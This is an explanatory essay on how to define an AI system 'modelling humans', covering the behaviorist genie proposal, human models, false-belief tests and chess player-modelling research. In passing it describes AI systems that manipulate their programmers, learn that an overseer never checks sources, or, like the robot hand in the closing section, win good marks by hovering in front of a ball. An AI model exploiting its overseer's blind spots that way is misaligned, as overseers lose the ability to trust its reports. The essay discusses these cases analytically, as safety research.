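# What counts as an AI system modelling humans

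## Where the question comes from, and the terms it needs

In research on AI safety, a human model is anything in an AI system that carries or uses information about people. Some human models are easy to recognise, such as the one in a program built to predict which of two adverts a customer will click. A less clear case is a program that has studied only bridge designs and has learned the usual height of a footbridge railing. Nobody has told it anything about people, but railing heights depend on how tall people are, so one could argue either way about whether the program models humans.

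The answer matters because some researchers argue that advanced AI would be safer if it did not model humans, or modelled them less. Roughly, a system that knows little about people is less able to manipulate them, and their approval of its work is better evidence that the work is good. Other researchers think the idea is unworkable, or not worth its drawbacks. Both groups need a way to tell whether a particular system models humans. For example, if a company says its protein-design system does not model humans, nobody can check the claim until someone defines what would count.

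### The behaviorist genie

The proposal dates from 2015 at the latest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about it on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The term "genie" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a genie as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out a series of human orders, each of limited scope, whereas a "sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own. In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, the designers have somehow kept the AI from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Such an AI might understand materials and machinery extremely well but have only a crude idea of what anyone is thinking. "Behaviorist" alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which studied behaviour and avoided talk of what goes on inside the head.

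Earlier drafts, which survive in the revision history on the forum LessWrong, used other names, including "Butlerian genie", after a commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against machines in the likeness of a human mind. One draft barred the AI from modelling minds in more detail than some "allowed cap", and a later edit replaced the cap with a whitelisted class of models. This changed the restriction from how much the AI knows about people to what kind of thing it knows. For example, it might be allowed to treat people as bodies that take up space and need air, but not to attribute beliefs to them. People who discuss human models still switch between these two kinds of limit.

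Yudkowsky hoped that one restriction would ease several problems at once, including manipulation of the programmers and "mindcrime", the mistreatment of simulated people who can suffer. He considered two kinds of design. One is an AI, possibly able to rewrite itself, that detects when a modelling problem is becoming a problem about minds and diverts it to the approved class. The other is an AI built to be bad at modelling people, which runs a known algorithm and cannot improve itself.

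The self-monitoring design might need a class of human models that is clearly safe and a reliable way to detect every attempt by the AI to model a human. Yudkowsky adds that this includes attempts to model anything else that humans partly affect, which greatly widens what must be detected, since humans partly affect rivers, prices and the genome of wheat. For the known-algorithm design, human monitors could approve each new domain before the AI models it, but he saw that this would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI tried to open a new human-modelling domain every second and someone had to check each one by hand.

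Nobody knew how to build such a restriction. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asked how to make an AI that does not know or want to know what is in your basement but is very good at predicting everything else in the world. Because most facts are linked to many others, he expected that naive solutions would leave the AI building something that was not technically a model of the basement but did the same job, since that would improve its other predictions. The same could happen with minds. He allowed that a practical exclusion might be good enough without being perfect, as it need not combine the best possible predictions about everything else with total ignorance of the forbidden subject.

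In a comment that Arbital preserves, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that people would accept such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that was more or less under control until it started thinking about people. He thought a bug like that would suggest something deeply wrong, which would cause trouble one way or another. In a separate exchange under Arbital's article on task-directed AGI, he argued that an AI cannot really carry out instructions unless it can make good predictions about the person who gives them. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI might make a burrito on request without being able to predict what humans would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

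One can agree with both of them. To make an acceptable burrito, an AI must have learned what people mean by the word and that the filling must be safe to eat. This is information about people, but much less than a theory of their minds. Whether such an AI breaks the rule against modelling humans depends on how one interprets the rule.

### "Human models" in the broad sense

The phrase "human models" became a term of the debate in February 2019, when Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI published *Thoughts on Human Models* on MIRI's blog. The post starts from the fact that human values are hard to write down, so much safety research has the AI learn a model of them from what people say they want, what they do and what they approve of. Some approaches instead imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour, without directly aiming at preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019)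 called all of these human models and urged caution about AGI designs that use them, partly because such models could make audits weaker and could lead an AI to simulate people.

In their examples, the term covers a wide range of systems. The simplest is a highly accurate model of human yes/no approval, which takes a description of an outcome and returns the verdict a person would give. It could do this without any information about why the person says yes. A much richer example is an AI that replicates aspects of human cognition because that is the best way to automate some job. Replicating those aspects may also bring in information about human preferences that is hard to separate from them.

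An AI designing a mass transit system for a new city hasn't been asked to model anyone, but the trains are for people, and it is difficult even to state the task without referring to them. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that even highly abstract tasks reveal a little about people, because a set of puzzles contains information about whoever designed it.

So the term "human models" covers both an imitation of human thinking and a faint trace of a puzzle-setter's taste. The post is not entirely consistent about this either. Kumar and Garrabrant count imitated cognition as a human model, but then place human models among the procedures for *evaluating* preferences, meaning proxies such as approval, as opposed to what people would want on reflection. A program that copies how an accountant adds up a column fits the first description but not the second. They called the distinction rough, and their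 warnings do not depend on it, but anyone certifying a system as free of human models would have to choose between the two descriptions.

They also described human modelling as a "configuration bit", a switch that designers should set early to on or off. This is hard to reconcile with the leaking puzzles, because if every task leaks something, no system is ever fully "off". Two years later Garrabrant discussed the matter with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Bensinger (2021) published their conversation as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah objected to binary terms and proposed a scale from 0 to 10, which Garrabrant went along with. In Shah's view, a system's place on the scale depends mainly on the task people set it, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. Garrabrant thought that human oversight could give a system a good deal of information about humans even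 when its task was pure physics.

### Learning, rewards and graders

Most of this argument concerns systems that learn, such as neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it an example from the data, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this a huge number of times. Engineers don't enter the knowledge by hand. Any pattern in the data that helps reduce the error can end up in the parameters, including patterns that exist only because people produced the data. This is why Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world (one that a program builds by rule) to be much less likely to develop human models than an AI trained on human text and video.

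Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, which are called its internal activity. Researchers can record these numbers and search them for signs of what the network represents. Much of the practical difficulty arises because the numbers have no labels, such as "the user's beliefs", to show what they represent.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one, from what comes before. It can write by predicting one piece after another.

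Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of examples to copy. The system acts, something assigns the result a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from a fixed rule, such as one based on who won a game, or from a person's rating. Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict the rating a person would give. Kumar and Garrabrant's yes/no approval model could serve as one. The overseer is whoever or whatever does the judging, and a grader is an automated overseer that scores outputs. A grader may be a reward model, a language model with a marking scheme, or an ordinary program that checks whether code runs correctly.

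A system can learn about its overseer even when its developers want it to learn only about the task. In an example from *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), one user holds strawberries and other objects up to an AI's camera, and a second user, in a control room, presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The AI might learn the concept "strawberry" or the concept "whatever makes the second user press the button", since both fit the training examples equally well. When the AI later has to choose objects itself, only the button concept gives it a reason to study the second user's psychology.

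### Mutual information

When Kumar and Garrabrant want to say *how much* a system has to do with humans, they use a quantity from information theory. The mutual information between X and Y measures how far learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )

Here p(x, y) is the probability that X takes the value x and Y takes the value y, p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each value alone, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. With a base-2 logarithm, the result is in bits.

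Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result. Before the report, there is one bit of uncertainty about the coin. If the friend is always right, the report removes all of it, so the mutual information between coin and report is 1 bit. If the friend reports at random, each pair of values has probability ¼, which equals ½ × ½, so every logarithm in the formula is zero and the mutual information is 0 bits. If the friend is right nine times in ten, whichever way the coin lands, the two matching pairs have probability 0.45 each and the two mismatched pairs 0.05 each. The formula then gives 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits, a little over half the information from a friend who is always right.

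Kumar and Garrabrant use the measure in two ways. When they discuss audits, they mean the information that a system's *outputs* share with the human judgement that checks them, but when they discuss bugs, they mean the information that the system's *knowledge* shares with human preferences. The two can differ a lot, since a system may know a great deal about people that never shows in its output. Garrabrant used the measure again in 2021, in the conversation that Bensinger published. He said he expected that people inspecting a model could find out little more than whether it shares mutual information with humans.

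A pocket calculator and a careful bookkeeper give the same answers to the same sums, so over many random sums their answers share a lot of information. They match because both are correct, even though the calculator contains nothing about the bookkeeper. Conditional mutual information excludes this overlap by counting only what two things still share once the facts of the task are known.

### Three systems to test the terms on

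A definition of "human model" is only useful if it can classify real systems. Three kinds of system make good test cases because people played very different roles in their training.

One is a game player that learns only by playing itself. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network starts with random parameters. Given a board position, it outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore continuations and choose moves for both sides. When the game ends, the rules score it as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then moves the network's estimate towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those produced by the search,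 and the updated network plays the next games.

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, without any human games. After four hours of training it outperformed Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and in a 100-game match the fully trained version won 28 and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues also looked at the 12 openings most popular with human players, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero had found all 12 by itself and played them frequently during training. However, the researchers trained a separate network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

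The next test case is a language model trained only on text that people wrote, usually for other people to read, such as arguments, recipes, love letters and bug reports. Its developers train it only to predict the next piece of text, without specifying that it should represent the writers, and it learns whatever helps with prediction.

The last is the same kind of language model after further training against an automated grader. The model might write programs that the grader runs through a set of tests, or answers that another language model marks out of ten. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody needs to read any of the outputs during this training, but people wrote the text the model was first trained on, as well as the tests or the marking scheme.

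## An explicit model of a mind, a predictor of behaviour, and a regularity in what people make

Tom drops his keys in the bowl by the door and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia tidies up and puts the keys in the desk drawer. Where will Tom look first when he gets back? Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used this story in experiments on language models in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They had GPT-5 write it and many others, following the pattern of stories from earlier research on how people understand other minds.

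The right answer is the bowl, since Tom doesn't know Mia has moved his keys. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. They like such stories because the person will look where the object isn't, so anyone who tracks only the object gets the answer wrong.

Many systems could answer "the bowl", and not all of them have to model Tom to do so. Here are three hypothetical ones. The *association system* was trained on thousands of false-belief stories in which the original hiding place is nearly always mentioned first and is nearly always the answer, so it has learned to reply with whichever container comes first in the text. The *answer predictor* has learned from a huge collection of stories and human readers' answers to output the answer that most readers would give to a new story. The *belief tracker* keeps one entry for where the keys are and another for where Tom thinks they are. When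 Mia tidies up, only the first entry changes, because Tom is out. The system uses the second entry to predict where Tom will look.

### Four grades of human model

A regularity is a statistical pattern in text, objects or tasks that exists because people made them, and that a system learns without representing any person. Examples are the tendency of authors to mention an object's original hiding place first and the usual height of a footbridge railing. A system can match what people do without having learned such a regularity. AlphaZero would presumably have arrived at the popular human chess openings even if no human had ever played them.

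A regularity can carry information about people, but it often depends on its surroundings to do so. In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) imagines directions from your house to his that count turns, intersections and houses. The directions never state where he lives, and you can't work it out without following them, either on the streets or on a detailed map. Still, if you ended up at the bus depot, you could fairly complain that he had given you the wrong information. Similarly, the association system's rule leads to Tom's belief as long as authors keep telling these stories in the usual order.

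A behavioural predictor maps situations to what people do or say, with no separate parts for their beliefs, wants or errors. A system reaches this grade when its outputs track people's behaviour itself, and so stay accurate when someone rewrites the story or redesigns the object. The answer predictor qualifies, but it predicts the readers' behaviour, not Tom's.

An explicit model of a mind has internal variables that stand for someone's beliefs, wants or errors. These variables can change independently, and the system uses them to predict or plan. For example, a belief tracker might have an entry for where Tom thinks the keys are. If that entry changed every time the keys moved, it would just be a second copy of the keys' location. If the tracker stored the entry but never used it, it would have no effect. A behavioural predictor becomes an explicit model of a mind when it gains such variables,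 even if its predictions don't improve.

The highest grade is a simulation detailed enough to share a person's properties. To simulate Tom, a system would have to go through something like the steps Tom's mind goes through. It might recall the clink of the keys in the bowl, want a shower, and reach for the bowl out of habit. An explicit model can hold the entry "Tom's annoyance: 0.8" while nothing in the system is annoyed. A model becomes a simulation when its process resembles the person, and whether the resemblance is close enough depends on which property one cares about. A simulation might share Tom's memory but not his moods, and whether it could share his capacity to suffer is a separate moral question.

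### Changing the story

All three systems get the original story right, but they come apart when someone changes it.

| Version of the story | Right answer | Association system | Answer predictor | Belief tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl |
| The story opens by mentioning that the desk drawer is empty | Bowl | Drawer | Bowl | Bowl |
| Through the window, Tom sees Mia move the keys | Drawer | Bowl | Drawer | Drawer |
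| Mia moves the keys ten times, Tom sees some of the moves, and most readers lose track | The last place where Tom saw them | The first place in the text | The readers' usual mistake | The last place where Tom saw them |

The empty-drawer and window versions identify the association system, but they don't distinguish the answer predictor from the belief tracker, because a good predictor of human answers will also be right whenever human readers find a version easy. The ten-move version does distinguish them, because it leads readers to give wrong answers about Tom.

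Even this isn't conclusive. A system might give the readers' wrong answer because it has an explicit model of a confused reader's mind rather than Tom's, perhaps with a variable for how many moves the reader can remember.

One can also keep the story and change the question, for example by asking what Tom would tell a friend who phones to ask where his keys are, or whether he would be surprised to see them if he opened the drawer to get a pen. The belief tracker can use Tom's entry to answer both questions. The answer predictor has to learn how readers respond to each type of question, and its answers might be inconsistent. It could predict that Tom will look in the bowl but will tell his friend that the keys are in the drawer. Tsvilodub and colleagues call representations of mental states that a system reuses across tasks "social world models", and they found suggestive evidence of them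 in language models.

### Two meanings of "explicit"

"Explicit" can mean that designers wrote something into a system, or that the running system represents something in a separable, usable form, whether designers put it there or the system learned it. An explicit model of a mind is explicit in the second sense.

Cummins uses a chess program to show how the two meanings differ. Suppose the programmer writes a rule telling the program to bring its queen out early in the game. The programmer believes this is a good idea, but the running program just executes the rule. It has no representation of the rule that it could reason with or check against evidence. Cummins compares it to a rubber band, which "executes" the rule that it should stretch when someone pulls it. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because other instructions make it build and update a record of the board.

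A designer could handle the case of Tom's keys in the same way, with the rule "if the person was away when the object moved, answer with the old place". The rule comes from the designer's understanding of false beliefs and is visible in the code. But a program that only executes this rule has no entry for what Tom believes, so it is a behavioural predictor. Nobody writes anything about beliefs into a neural network, yet training might produce a separable pattern of activity that stands for Tom's belief. An auditor who looked only at the source code would misclassify both the rule-based program and such a network.

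Cummins took the chess example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had heard a designer criticise a rival program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in that program stated this aim. Dennett later distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes his definition of explicit representation. Roughly, the system must contain, in the relevant place, a physical structure that has a meaning within some system of symbols, and a mechanism for reading it. Information is implicit if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. If the belief tracker has the entries "keys: drawer" and "Tom thinks: bowl", it implicitly represents that Tom is wrong, even if it never computes this.

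Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains tacit representation with Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. The calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2 without consulting a stored rule of arithmetic. Engineers built its circuits to behave in accordance with the rules. Spitzer contrasts this with a calculator that looks up its answers in a table. The entries in the table would be explicit representations, because the calculator uses them as representations.

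A table that pairs each story with "bowl" or "drawer" contains many explicit representations, but they represent answers, and none represents a belief. So when we ask whether a system has an explicit model of a human, we also have to ask what it represents explicitly.

Dennett's definition concerns structure, while the cognitive scientist David Kirsh put more weight on use. Kirsh's *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) warned against judging mental representations by the standards of written words, which have a definite location and keep their meaning when moved. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) quotes him as saying that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed, retrieved" or otherwise put to use. According to Chandler, Kirsh's limit is constant time, meaning that the work of accessing the information doesn't grow with the size of the problem.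 By this standard, the numeral "5" represents the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, since most readers would have to calculate the root.

The keys story contains everything needed to work out Tom's belief. A system that had to reread the story and work out the belief again for every question would represent it less explicitly than the belief tracker, which just reads an entry. This difference matters when researchers look for beliefs inside a language model. The story is in the model's input, and they could work out Tom's belief from that alone, so finding some way to extract it from the model's internal activity is not much of a discovery.

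Steiner objects that accounts based on ease of use confuse information a system could access with information it is accessing. A neural network's parameters store a lot of information that it isn't using at any given moment. He requires a distinct structure that carries the information at the time in question. The structure can be spread over many neurons that also help represent other things, as long as one can identify it by its role. This requirement seems sensible for AI systems too, since we shouldn't expect a single neuron to represent Tom's belief.

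### A theory of mind and the models built with it

Tom's entry exists only while a system is dealing with Tom, but the ability to create such entries can last much longer. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a theory of mind from the models built with it. The theory is general and might include the principle that people act on their beliefs to get what they want. A model applies the theory to one situation, such as Tom and his keys. The paper compares this to the difference between Newtonian mechanics and a diagram of the forces on a single object.

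Their proposal is to treat a theory of mind as a small programming language and each model as a program in that language. Their example is a real language called memo, which has special words such as "thinks", "wants" and "chooses". In a typical memo program, a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value. Suppose it is worth 10 to Tom to find his keys at the first attempt and 0 otherwise, and that he gives a probability of p to their being in the bowl and 1 − p to their being in the drawer. Then:

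P(Tom looks in the bowl first) = e^(10p) / (e^(10p) + e^(10(1 − p)))

If p is 0.95, Tom goes to the bowl more than 99.9% of the time. If he remembers that Mia has been tidying all week and p falls to 0.6, he goes there about 88% of the time. The formula doesn't include the actual location of the keys, so one can change Tom's belief and the keys' location independently.

Memo enforces this separation. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he has gone to. If a programmer forgets to have Zoe average over the possibilities and makes her choice depend directly on Ali's bar, she acts on information she doesn't have, and memo raises an error. WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models of any kind, runs an equivalent program without an error and predicts that the two are almost certain to meet. A programmer could build the correct model in either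 language, but only memo rules out the incoherent one. Chandra and colleagues say this is why memo can count as a theory of mind and WebPPL can't.

A system can have a theory of mind without currently having a model of anyone. A language model that isn't processing any text has no model of a particular person, but it may be able to create one as soon as it reads about them. Conversely, a shop's program might model a customer with hand-coded variables for what they want and can afford, but have no ability to model anybody in any other situation. A company that says its system contains no models of people could be right about that and still be overlooking a theory of mind in the parameters.

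Theories of mind can also be incomplete. Chandra and colleagues discuss a 2006 model of how children come to understand false beliefs. The model starts with a four-variable network in which a person pursues their goals according to the true state of the world. After observing how people behave, it learns a five-variable network in which the person acts on a belief that depends on what they have perceived. In the keys example, the four-variable network wrongly predicts that Tom will go straight to the drawer, but it still represents what he wants. So a system that fails false-belief tasks can have an explicit model of part of a mind.

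### Kinds or degrees

Shah treats human modelling as a matter of degree, using a scale from 0 to 10. Garrabrant joked that this gave them one dimension instead of zero.

One dimension may still be too few, because how much a system models people doesn't determine the grade of model it has. A retailer's behavioural predictor might have learned from a billion purchases but have no variables for anyone's beliefs or wants, while a toy program might contain only the belief tracker's two entries. The retailer's system has vastly more information about people and would presumably score much higher on Shah's scale. Yet only the toy has an explicit model of a mind, even though Tom's entry, which can be either "bowl" or "drawer", holds at most one bit. Shah's scale puts the two in the right order if the danger lies in how much a system knows about people, but it is misleading if the danger lies in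 a system's ability to represent what someone believes.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about explicitness. Jerry Fodor's slogan, which Steiner quotes, was "No intentional causation without explicit representation". On this view, a thought that causes behaviour must be physically present as a symbol, and either the symbol is there or it isn't. *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) describes as typical a similarly strict definition, which requires a physically discrete object for each item of data. Andy Clark instead placed explicitness on two dimensions, how easily a system can use the information and in how many ways. *Explicitness with psychological ground* takes an intermediate position, keeping a requirement about structure but treating explicitness as continuous.

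Clark's two dimensions fit the awkward cases better. Suppose a researcher changes the activity that seems to stand for Tom's belief, and this changes the system's prediction of where Tom looks but not its prediction of what he tells his friend. Reporting which predictions changed is probably more useful than insisting on a yes or no answer to whether the system has an explicit model of Tom's mind. The clear cases still differ in kind, though, and the grades don't quite form a single ranking. Someone might one day copy Tom's brain into a computer neuron by neuron without understanding how it works. The copy would be a simulation of Tom, even if it contained no variable for his belief that the rest of the system could use.

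Some people would say that the line between a behavioural predictor and an explicit model of a mind disappears once the predictions are good enough. Suppose Mia puts the keys in one of four places, ten times in a row, and each time Tom either sees this or doesn't. Each step has eight possible versions, so there are 8¹⁰ different stories, or a little over a billion. A predictor that memorised the answers would need an entry for each one. The belief tracker needs only its two entries and a short rule. When Mia puts the keys somewhere, it updates the entry for the keys, and if Tom saw it, it updates his entry too. A network that gets all these stories right but is too small to store a billion answers has probably learned something like the rule.

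Dennett blurs the line more radically. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counts anything whose performance one can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". By that standard, one could say that the answer predictor thinks Tom thinks the keys are in the bowl. One could say the same of the association system, as long as nobody mentions the drawer first. This may be a reasonable way to talk about beliefs, but it can't help classify systems that give the same answers for different reasons.

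Accurate prediction doesn't logically require a model of a mind. The usual counterexample is a lookup table with an entry for every possible story. The table would never be wrong about Tom, but no part of it would stand for what he believes, and changing one entry would change only one answer. This example applies less well to real systems, because nobody can build a table that covers everything people do. A real network might instead have a collection of shortcuts that works on common stories and fails on strange ones.

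It might also learn something simpler than a belief. In all billion stories, remembering where Tom last saw the keys is enough. That is a fact about what was in front of Tom's eyes, which even a strict behaviourist could accept. But this rule gives the wrong answer if Mia phones Tom to tell him about the drawer, or lies and says that the keys are in her coat. To handle everything Tom might see, hear or guess, and to predict what he will do, say and be surprised by, a compact system would almost have to combine all of this in one variable. It is hard to see how that variable would differ from a representation of Tom's belief.

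## Humans in general, one person, or the overseer

A system that tracks where Tom thinks his keys are has a model of Tom's mind, but it may have no model of the researcher who marks its answers. When someone says that a system models humans, it therefore helps to specify which humans they mean.

Suppose a language model writes summaries of medical studies, and a rater called Nadia scores them during training. The system could learn about any of these targets:

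| Target | Something the system might learn |
| --- | --- |
| Agents of any kind | Anything with a goal tends to go around obstacles |
| Humans in general | People lose track of long sentences |
| A population | Doctors know what a placebo is |
| A role | Raters skim when they earn money per summary |
| One individual | Nadia hates semicolons |
| The overseer | Whoever scores these summaries never opens the original studies |
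| The judging procedure | A summary of more than 200 words loses a point |

"Overseer" describes someone's relation to the system, not what sort of person they are. Nadia is the overseer now, but next month it could be a panel of doctors or a program. A system that has read all her emails might know her well without knowing that she scores its work. A system might also learn that its overseer never opens the studies, but not know who the overseer is.

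People may also judge differently in a role than they would for themselves. As a rater, Nadia follows the company's guidelines, so she might give full marks to a summary she would never finish reading at home. The judging procedure can also change while the overseer stays the same. If the company gives Nadia ten minutes per summary instead of one, she'll catch more errors, though her opinions about errors haven't changed.

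Some knowledge carries over from one target to another. Nadia is human, so she probably loses track of long sentences too. But the system can't learn about the semicolons from knowledge of humans in general, however much it has.

### How much it helps to know who someone is

To find out whether a system models a particular person, one can check how much better it predicts them once it knows who they are. In chess, the gain would be:

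G = average of [ log₂ p(move | position, player) − log₂ p(move | position) ]

Suppose the system gives a move a 25% chance without the player's identity and a 50% chance with it. If the player makes that move, the gain is 1 bit. If the probability falls from 50% to 25% instead, the gain is −1 bit. With two perfect predictors, G would equal the conditional mutual information between the player's identity and the move, given the position. Real predictors aren't perfect, and a poor baseline can make G look too large.

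Chess is a good place to try this because billions of games are on record and every player has a rating. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that use AlphaZero's design but are trained on human games to predict the next move a person would make instead of finding the best one. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, and the bands ran from 1100 (weak amateurs) to 1900 (strong ones). The test used 10,000 other games per band, leaving out moves made in a hurry and each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart.

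The best Maia network predicted 52.9% of moves, and each network did best on players close to the rating band it was trained on. Stockfish matched human moves between 33% and 41% of the time. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, reached 46%, although it learns from games against itself. Leela and a human often agree because both find the right move. So a system can predict nearly half of what people do in some domain without having learned anything about people. One weaker version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100 or 1900, which suggests that it wasn't modelling any particular kind of player.

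Maia models people only as populations. Its network for players rated 1500 makes the same prediction for all of them. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained the network for 1900-rated players further on one person's games, and did this for 400 people. The personal versions were on average 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best Maia network for each player, although the researchers had expected individual differences to be too faint to help much. The advantage lasted into late positions that weren't in the network's training data, so it didn't come only from memorising a player's favourite openings.

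The personal versions were worse than Maia at predicting everyone else's moves. In learning about one player, the network had lost some of what it had learned about players in general. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also used the personal versions to identify players. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, they picked the right person 98% of the time by checking whose version predicted the moves best. They did slightly better when they used only the player's serious mistakes.

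### Newer models of single players

The personal versions of Maia needed about 5,000 games per player, which is more than 99% of people on the chess site Lichess have played. Its successor, *Maia-2* (2024), combined all the skill levels in one network, with a short list of numbers for each level. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), Tang, Jiao and colleagues gave each player a list instead. They first trained the network on people who had played many games. For a newcomer, they started with the numbers of the most similar of those players and adjusted them to the newcomer's games. Twenty games were enough for a clear improvement.

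Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted Maia-2 to 16 champions of the 20th century and gained much less. The results below come from different sets of games, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Players | Source | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amateurs with 1,000 games | McIlroy-Young and colleagues | 52.7% | 49.7% |
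| Amateurs with 5,000 games | McIlroy-Young and colleagues | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| Amateurs with 40,000 games | McIlroy-Young and colleagues | 52.8% | 58.0% |
| Lichess players, using 20 games each | Tang and colleagues | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| 16 champions | Sogliuzzo and colleagues | 45.0% | 45.5% |

These gains are small, but they add up over many moves, and nobody could get close to 100% because the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Tang and colleagues report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprise in bits, where a move with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p. With 20 games per player, perplexity fell from 4.53 to 4.30, so G is about 0.08 bits per move. Over the roughly 800 positions in 20 games, that adds up to about 64 bits, while singling out one player among 1,100 takes only about 10. Part of the gain is not due to identity, because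 the shared network had changed too, but even a quarter of it would be enough. A network that Tang and colleagues trained to recognise 1,100 players named the right one from about 20 games 89% of the time.

Accuracy can also fail to measure what is distinctive about someone. When Sogliuzzo and colleagues let their champion models search ahead, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, but the mix of moves became more like the champion's. The distance between the two mixes fell from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. They warn that the search may just have smoothed out the mix. Still, a model could imitate Bobby Fischer's general style well without being able to guess his next move reliably.

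Another problem with the champions is that Maia-2 puts everyone rated above 2000 in the same group, so fitting it to one champion might teach it how champions play in general as well as how that one plays. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) avoids most of this by starting from a network that is already given both players' exact ratings. For players rated above 2500, adding the identity of the player to move reduced the average surprise by only about 0.4%.

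The cleanest test is in *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026), which compared predictions of moves by eight top grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, using the right player's identity, a wrong one or none. The right identity gave the best predictions for all eight players, but the gain over no identity was only about 0.01 bits per move. With one of the two methods, a wrong identity still produced a bit over a third of the gain, presumably by capturing what the eight players have in common, which is knowledge of a small population. With the other method, a wrong identity was worse than none.

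Hanna also kept every game between the eight players out of the training data, then had the models play each other. With the second method, of all 40,320 ways to match the models to the players, the correct one put the models' choice of openings closest to the real games. So the models had learned something about each person that carried over to opponents that person never faced in the training data.

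It isn't clear why the gains are so much smaller for top players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also had less success with grandmasters in early attempts. They suspected that the strongest players mostly choose near-perfect moves, which would leave less room for individuality. But they retrained the whole network for each person, while the newer methods adjust only a short list of numbers, so the method may also matter.

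### The person in the conversation

Most people who talk to a chatbot did not help judge it during training. They are individual people but not its overseers, unless the developer uses their ratings to train it further.

An AI system may learn something about an individual without being told who they are. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves, the best result so far for a model of players in general. Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when it was given the previous seven positions as well as the current one. The best move hardly ever depends on those earlier positions, but they can reveal what the player is planning or tends to overlook.

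A conversation contains many more clues about the person writing. Someone who wants help with their A-level chemistry homework is probably a British teenager. Training a language model to predict text should reward it for using such clues, because a teenager and a retired chemist will continue the same sentence differently.

There is good evidence that language models can use information about one person. Hanna cites work by Park and colleagues, who built language-model agents of 1,052 real people from interviews and surveys. On new survey questions, the agents matched people's answers 86% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Tang and colleagues also tried their chess method on writers. They trained a language model on 100 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, then adapted it to other authors from a few pages of text.

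In both cases, though, researchers deliberately gave the model material about the person and trained or prompted it to imitate them. How much a chatbot infers about whoever is typing is a separate issue. One could test this by changing a clue, such as "A-level" to "PhD", while keeping the question the same. If the explanation gets harder, the system has at least detected the person's level of education.

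The word "user" can be misleading here. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) presents a method for working out what a "user" believes and intends, but its users are characters in stories like the one about Tom. The method keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, believes and wants, and checks possible answers against it. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on five sets of questions from about 73% to 96%. A system could answer every question about Tom correctly without being able to tell even roughly how old the person who typed in the story is.

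### Modelling the evaluator on purpose

Designers sometimes want a model of the overseer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good marks. If the designers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated those marks as praise for grasping the ball rather than for hovering in front of it.

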